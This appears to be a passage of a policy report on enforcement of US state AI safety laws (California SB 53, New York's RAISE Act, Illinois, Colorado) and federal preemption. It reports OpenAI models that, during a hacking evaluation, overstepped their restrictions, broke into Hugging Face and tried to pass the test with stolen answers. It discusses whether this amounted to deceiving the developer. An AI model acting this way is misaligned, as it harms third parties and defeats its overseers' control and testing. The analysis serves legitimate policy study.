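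The protection could last well into 2027. xAI has 28 days to ask for the injunction after Weiser's office adopts its final rules. If the office finishes on December 31, 2026 and the judge rules three months after xAI's deadline, violations will be exempt until about May 12, 2027, three years after Colorado passed its first AI law. The magistrate judge wrote that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". That claim was reasonable in April, when the law hadn't taken effect, but it will be harder to defend if someone loses a job because of a faulty algorithm in February 2027 and the attorney general can't investigate.

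Legislators then replaced the law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), they introduced the new bill on May 1, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Companies must now tell people when AI has materially influenced an important decision about them and let them ask for human review. Companies no longer have a special duty to prevent discrimination by AI, although the state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply. Until 2030, the AG must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing.

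It is unclear how much Trump's order influenced Colorado's decision to replace its AI law. The provisions that Colorado removed closely match the ones he had criticized, and the bill's sponsors said that repealing the old law would make xAI's lawsuit moot, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). But Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and his working group published a draft of the new approach on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Lawmakers also had reason to hurry in May, because the session was ending and the old law would have taken effect on June 30.

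Priebe and Riley (2026) conclude in *Colorado's AI Reset* that business pressure and the working group did most to change the law, while federal pressure sped up the final vote and strengthened the case for narrowing it. That seems about right, and Colorado would probably have weakened the law even without federal pressure.

The lawsuit more clearly caused the ban on enforcement, but xAI may have been mainly responsible for that. The court's order mentions an earlier version of the motion, which xAI and Weiser had filed without the Justice Department, so Weiser was apparently ready to hold off on enforcement without federal involvement. He also gave up little at the time, since legislators were about to rewrite a law that he thought needed fixing.

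California, by contrast, defended its law against a similar threat. xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta in December 2025 over a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law (Law360, *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*). xAI has appealed. A threat of override probably works best where the state's own leaders already have doubts about the law.

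Colorado also kept passing AI laws in areas where federal officials objected less. In the same session, legislators passed a law requiring chatbot operators to estimate users' ages and prepare for conversations about suicide. Weiser's office is writing rules for both laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

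Businesses asked for more time to comply. In October, Weiser's office promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a promise doesn't bind anyone later. The objection is sound, and it applies to consumers too. Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, and Colorado doesn't allow a third in a row. Once the court allows enforcement, his successor could enforce the new law strictly or barely at all.

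### The case for one national rule

The best argument for uniformity is that California's rules on how developers build models, including any mistakes in them, affect people in other states, who can't vote for California's legislators. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and technical specialists that no state attorney general can match. A careful national regulator might do better than 51 attorney general offices, most of which have few or no engineers.

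A federal statute could also create powers that the states lack. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the act would let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would allow fines on developers of up to $10 million per violation per day. New York's amended RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The Institute for Law & AI says that without such a statute, federal officials may fall back on legally doubtful powers not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company.

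This is a strong case for a federal law, but a much weaker one for removing the state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have produced uniformity by blocking state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Even a strict federal statute does little if the official in charge won't enforce it. The president can fire a cabinet secretary who enforces it too eagerly, but not an elected state attorney general. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. Having many enforcers makes companies nervous, but it also protects the public if one of them does nothing.

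Conflicting state rules seem to have placed only a modest burden on frontier developers so far, since New York based its law on California's. The case for uniformity would become stronger if states imposed incompatible requirements, for example if one required developers to delete test records that another required them to keep.

A federal floor would give every state the same minimum and keep state attorneys general as a backup, but someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. For example, federal law might require an outside audit every year, while a state requires one every two years but lets the auditor examine unreleased models. A developer could argue that the state law is weaker, the attorney general could argue that it is stronger, and the litigation might delay audits for years.

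## Who enforces state AI safety laws

Congress hasn't overridden the state AI safety laws, so developers still have to obey them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws deal with catastrophic risks, which attorneys general have little career incentive to look for. SB 53 also didn't require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, and its maximum fine is too small to matter to a large developer.

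### The terms in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the attorney general can seek fines only from large ones. A startup with $5 billion from investors but no revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without risking these fines.

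Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control.

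A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Under both laws, the company writes its own safety standard, and the state can punish it for breaking that standard or misleading people about it. Neither law sets how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends this approach by arguing that companies have much of the technical expertise and that their disclosures will give officials evidence for better laws later.

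| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
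| Who can sue for the main fines | AG only | AG only |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add reporting rules | Almost none | Yes, for the new office |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes, for some safety staff | None |

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a note by the law firm Kilpatrick, gave the date as July 1, 2027, but it covered the earlier version that Hochul signed in December 2025.

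California sends incident reports to emergency officials, who may pass them to other state agencies but don't have to tell the attorney general. The attorney general is the only official who can sue, and may never see the evidence. The New York office that receives reports must at least consider telling that state's attorney general. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

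California's AG can also hear directly from employees. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the AG, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, but it covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group. The law also doesn't list outside safety evaluators as people employees may tell, so its protection probably wouldn't have covered the three safety employees OpenAI fired over alleged disclosures to evaluators.

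### The Illinois law

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require an outside audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 also required annual audits, according to Kilpatrick, but the final text doesn't.

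The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start only on January 1, 2028, giving companies another year to prepare, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the bill as Particle News described it, incident reports will go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. The Illinois attorney general will therefore receive reports directly, whereas California's depends on another office to pass them on.

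Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Few large developers could afford to leave all three.

### Why no law required a report of the Hugging Face attack

California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition has four categories:

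- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

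The attack on Hugging Face didn't physically injure anyone, and nobody has suggested that it did close to $1 billion in damage. That rules out every category except deception. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under these laws a loss of control without an injury isn't a reportable incident.

SB 53 excludes some safety evaluations, but the exclusion probably didn't apply to the one OpenAI was running. It covers tests designed to elicit deceptive behavior, as a guide by the evaluation group METR also notes, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad.

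It is less clear that the models deceived OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating, but getting around a restriction isn't by itself deception. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have just used every available means of solving the task. The public accounts they had in July didn't show whether the models tried to hide what they were doing.

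The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the attack too far removed from mass injury or billion-dollar damage. One could argue the opposite, since a model that finds an unknown software flaw and breaks into another company without instructions seems quite capable of doing worse. California agreed with OpenAI that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). No court has ruled on the question.

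A company often can't know whether a model deceived it, or how dangerous the behavior was, until it has investigated, so the state receives no report until then. By that point, the company has already answered the questions that the report should help the state ask.

New York's RAISE Act wouldn't have required a report either, because it wasn't in force in July 2026 and its definition is the same as California's. But the bill that New York's legislature originally passed probably would have. That version was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, or about March 19, 2026. As Kilpatrick describes it, developers would have had to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, including from autonomous behavior or failed safeguards. OpenAI could still have disputed how much the attack revealed about that risk, but it couldn't have relied on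 the absence of injury or deception. The amendments Hochul demanded removed what was probably the only state rule that would have covered the attack.

A mandatory report wouldn't necessarily have told officials much. Both laws require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's public account contained more. If OpenAI discovered the attack on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the breach, its report would have been due on July 19 in New York and July 31 in California. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on July 21, so California officials could have learned of it from the news ten days before receiving the official report.

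California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it, as KQED notes, but no similar rule requires a developer to disclose that its model carried out the hack.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now thinks choosing a narrower law was a mistake, according to Pho. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals include wider incident reporting and a power to order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's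 *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of any unexpected event that reveals advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that shows a failure of safety or security. This requirement would easily have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would also produce many more reports, so they suggest relaxed deadlines for less urgent events and periodic reports on unreleased models.

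New York may be able to improve its incident reporting without a new statute. The new office probably can't rewrite the definition of an incident, but it can consider additional reporting requirements. That could take a long time. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

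### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53's first public test came in February 2026, a month after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required for that category (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

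OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It said its framework required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and its experts' judgment, it said, it had found no such autonomy in the model. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

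The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy measures. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found them unambiguous.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In September the California Department of Justice said it was still monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. Bonta doesn't appear to have taken any public step on the complaint by early December, ten months after the Midas Project made it. He may have investigated and agreed with OpenAI, or he may not have investigated at all.

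A good-faith mistake wouldn't necessarily have protected OpenAI. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the separate duty to follow the framework has no such exception. Bonta would have had to persuade a judge that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI hadn't used them, but not that anyone had lied.

The dispute also shows how a company can benefit from writing a vague framework, because the more precisely it describes its safeguards, the easier it is for an AG to show that it didn't follow them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low floor, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which may leave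 less room for vagueness.

### An illustration of deterrence

Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend another month on safeguards that its framework requires. A company that cares only about money will release it now if

G > p × F

where G is the gain from releasing a month earlier, p is the chance that an AG sues and wins, and F is the fine.

The smallest company that can be fined under SB 53 has annual revenue of just over $500 million, or about $42 million a month. Suppose the early release brings in extra profit equal to a quarter of a month's revenue, and p is 10 percent. The table compares this company with one with $20 billion in revenue. All the numbers except the revenue threshold and the $1 million maximum fine are invented.

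| | Smallest company covered | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Gain from releasing a month earlier | $10.4 million | $417 million |
| Expected fine for one violation (10% of $1 million) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fine needed to cancel out the gain | $104 million | $4.2 billion |

Even if the attorney general were certain to sue and win, the smaller company would gain more than ten times what it paid in fines. The maximum fine doesn't grow with the company, so it deters the richest developers least. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation changes little.

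SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, and the result could change if a judge treated each day without the required safeguards as a separate violation. A month's delay would then expose the company to about $30 million in penalties, enough to deter the smaller company if it expected to lose in court, but not the larger one.

A lawsuit could also hurt a company beyond the fine by frightening customers, delaying a share sale or leading employees to quit. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so Bonta could probably treat a violation as an unlawful business practice under California's unfair competition law and ask for a court order. An order to withdraw a model until its safeguards were ready would take away the gain from releasing it early.

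The fines fit the reporting duties better. Filing a report might cost a company $20,000 in staff time. If staying silent carries a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $100,000, so filing is cheaper. But if nobody outside the company knows about the incident and the chance falls to 1 percent, the expected fine is only $10,000, which is less than the cost of filing.

### Six enforcement designs

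Legislators could raise the fines, but a larger fine has no effect if the attorney general never learns of the violation or decides not to sue. The table compares six ways of organizing enforcement against the four tests of reliability. Nobody has tried most of these six approaches on AI developers, so the entries are judgments.

| Design | Knowledge | Will | Evenness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
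| AG alone | Poor without reports or tips | Depends on one person | Hard for outsiders to check | Small fines, unless another law applies |
| Specialist office | Good if it can hire engineers | Steadier, but exposed to the governor | Good for routine checks | Weak if it can't stop a release |
| Private right of action | Poor before a lawsuit, better during one | Strong if there is money to win | Tilted toward rich defendants | Large payments, but perhaps little change in testing |
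| Required answers to complaints | Slightly better | Better | Much easier to check | Indirect |
| Outside auditors | Best, with full access | No direct change | Good if all companies face the same standard | Depends on who acts on the findings |
| Joint enforcement | Better through sharing | One keen AG can bring in others | Better if both parties take part | Larger combined penalties |

### The attorney general alone or a specialist office

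Leaving enforcement to the attorney general (AG) costs the state least, because the office already exists. The main objection is that the law goes unenforced if the AG isn't interested. Since at least 2009, for example, Texas has had a law against collecting people's fingerprints and face scans without consent, and only the AG can enforce it. The first lawsuit, against Meta, came in 2022 and ended in a $1.4 billion settlement in 2024. The law was powerful once an AG used it, but for more than a decade companies had little reason to fear it.

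New York's new office will have more reason to pay attention because the RAISE Act is its only job. Large developers will fund it in proportionate shares, so it won't compete for money with fraud cases such as roofing scams. If it hired ten engineers at $400,000 each and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $800,000 a year, a trivial amount for companies of that size.

The office has limited enforcement power. It can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one, but if a developer violates its safety framework or fails to report an incident, the attorney general has to sue. A developer that never filed a disclosure statement would owe $365,000 a year, plus an amount equal to any unpaid share of the office's costs.

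The same department has much stronger powers over banks. In August 2012 it accused the British bank Standard Chartered of hiding transactions with Iran and threatened to revoke its license to operate in New York. About a week later, the bank agreed to pay $340 million, before federal authorities had finished their own investigations. An AI developer doesn't need a comparable license, but it has to file a statement about its owners and contacts. The office can't reject that statement on the grounds that a model is unsafe.

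Critics of specialist offices also worry about capture. An office that deals with the same five companies every week may start to adopt their view of problems, and the governor, who appoints the head of the department, may want those companies to invest in the state. The pool of experts is also small. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. The state needs these experts, but they will often know that a developer could be their next employer.

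### Private lawsuits

The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action, and only the attorney general can recover fines under SB 53. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under SB 53, but a member of the public can't use it to sue over a missing risk assessment.

Illinois's 2008 law lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in one such case before Texas had sued anyone under its own biometric privacy law, which only the attorney general can enforce.

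That law also shows the main objection to private lawsuits, which is that damages can be far out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan could be a separate violation. The hamburger chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use company computers, had estimated that such a ruling could cost it more than $17 billion. Legislators limited how much each person could recover the next year. The threat of damages on that scale might well change an AI developer's behavior, but a company that had made a harmless mistake could face them too.

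A private right to sue would be harder to design for catastrophic risks, because a developer that skips a test may not have hurt anyone yet. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals, lets private parties sue in the public interest even if they were not injured. They must first give the company and public prosecutors, including the attorney general, 60 days' notice, and they can keep a quarter of any penalty. The lawsuits have persuaded some companies to remove chemicals from their products, but they have also led businesses to post so many warnings that people ignore them. An AI version might likewise lead developers to write longer safety frameworks without making their models safer, because missing paperwork is easier to prove in court than bad engineering.

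### Required answers to complaints

A simpler way to deal with an attorney general's silence is to require a public answer. Britain has done this since 2002 for certain consumer groups, which can submit a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to be harming consumers. The regulator then has 90 days to publish what it will do, if anything, and why.

In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice used this power to complain about payment protection insurance, which banks were selling to many borrowers who didn't need it or couldn't claim on it. The regulator opened a market study, and banks eventually paid customers tens of billions of pounds in compensation. Later court rulings and other regulators also contributed a lot to that result.

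A 90-day rule in California would have required Bonta to answer the Midas Project's complaint by about May 11, 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. If he had said that OpenAI's reading of its framework was reasonable, other developers would have known what the law required, and legislators would have known whether it needed fixing. An answer would also have made his decisions easier to compare if someone later filed a similar complaint against Anthropic.

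Attorneys general would object that a public answer can warn a company about an investigation. A law could let the AG postpone the details while a case is active, as long as the office gave a legislative committee a confidential explanation. It could also limit the right to an answer to qualified groups, as Britain does, to spare small offices from writing hundreds of answers. The AG could still decide not to sue, but would have to say whether the office had reviewed the complaint.

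### Outside auditors

An auditor can look for problems before anyone complains. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies comply with their own safety standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have asked the company what its framework meant by high cybersecurity risk. But a developer can pass this kind of audit by following a weak framework. Newsom's November proposals would address this by having the state set baseline standards and requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment.

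The other main objection is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

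Illinois law requires the developer to hire its own auditor, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the improved one. The state could copy the experiment by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be difficult with so few developers and so few people able to audit them, and an auditor might also hope to work for one of the companies later. Rechecking some of the audits would be easier, though the state would need a few engineers on its staff.

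California is building up its supply of AI auditors. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As the governor describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an annual audit.

### Joint enforcement by several states

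The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois could also enforce their laws together. The laws define an incident the same way, which would make this easier because one set of facts could prove a violation in all three states. An office with a good engineer could lend that engineer to the others, and a company would find it harder to outlast three offices than one.

But the combined fines would be small. California and New York together could seek $2 million for a first failure to report an incident, a fifth of what the smaller company in the illustration gained by releasing its model a month early. The three AGs are also all Democrats, so a company could call their case partisan. Republican AGs in other states, including the 15 who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, have no frontier safety law to enforce.

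Confidentiality rules could also slow the three offices down. New York's office may share incident reports with "other governmental entities", which seems to include California's AG. California may share reports with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". It is unclear whether that last phrase covers another state's agencies. If it doesn't, California might not be allowed to send New York a report about a dangerous model, even though New York could send California a report about the same model.
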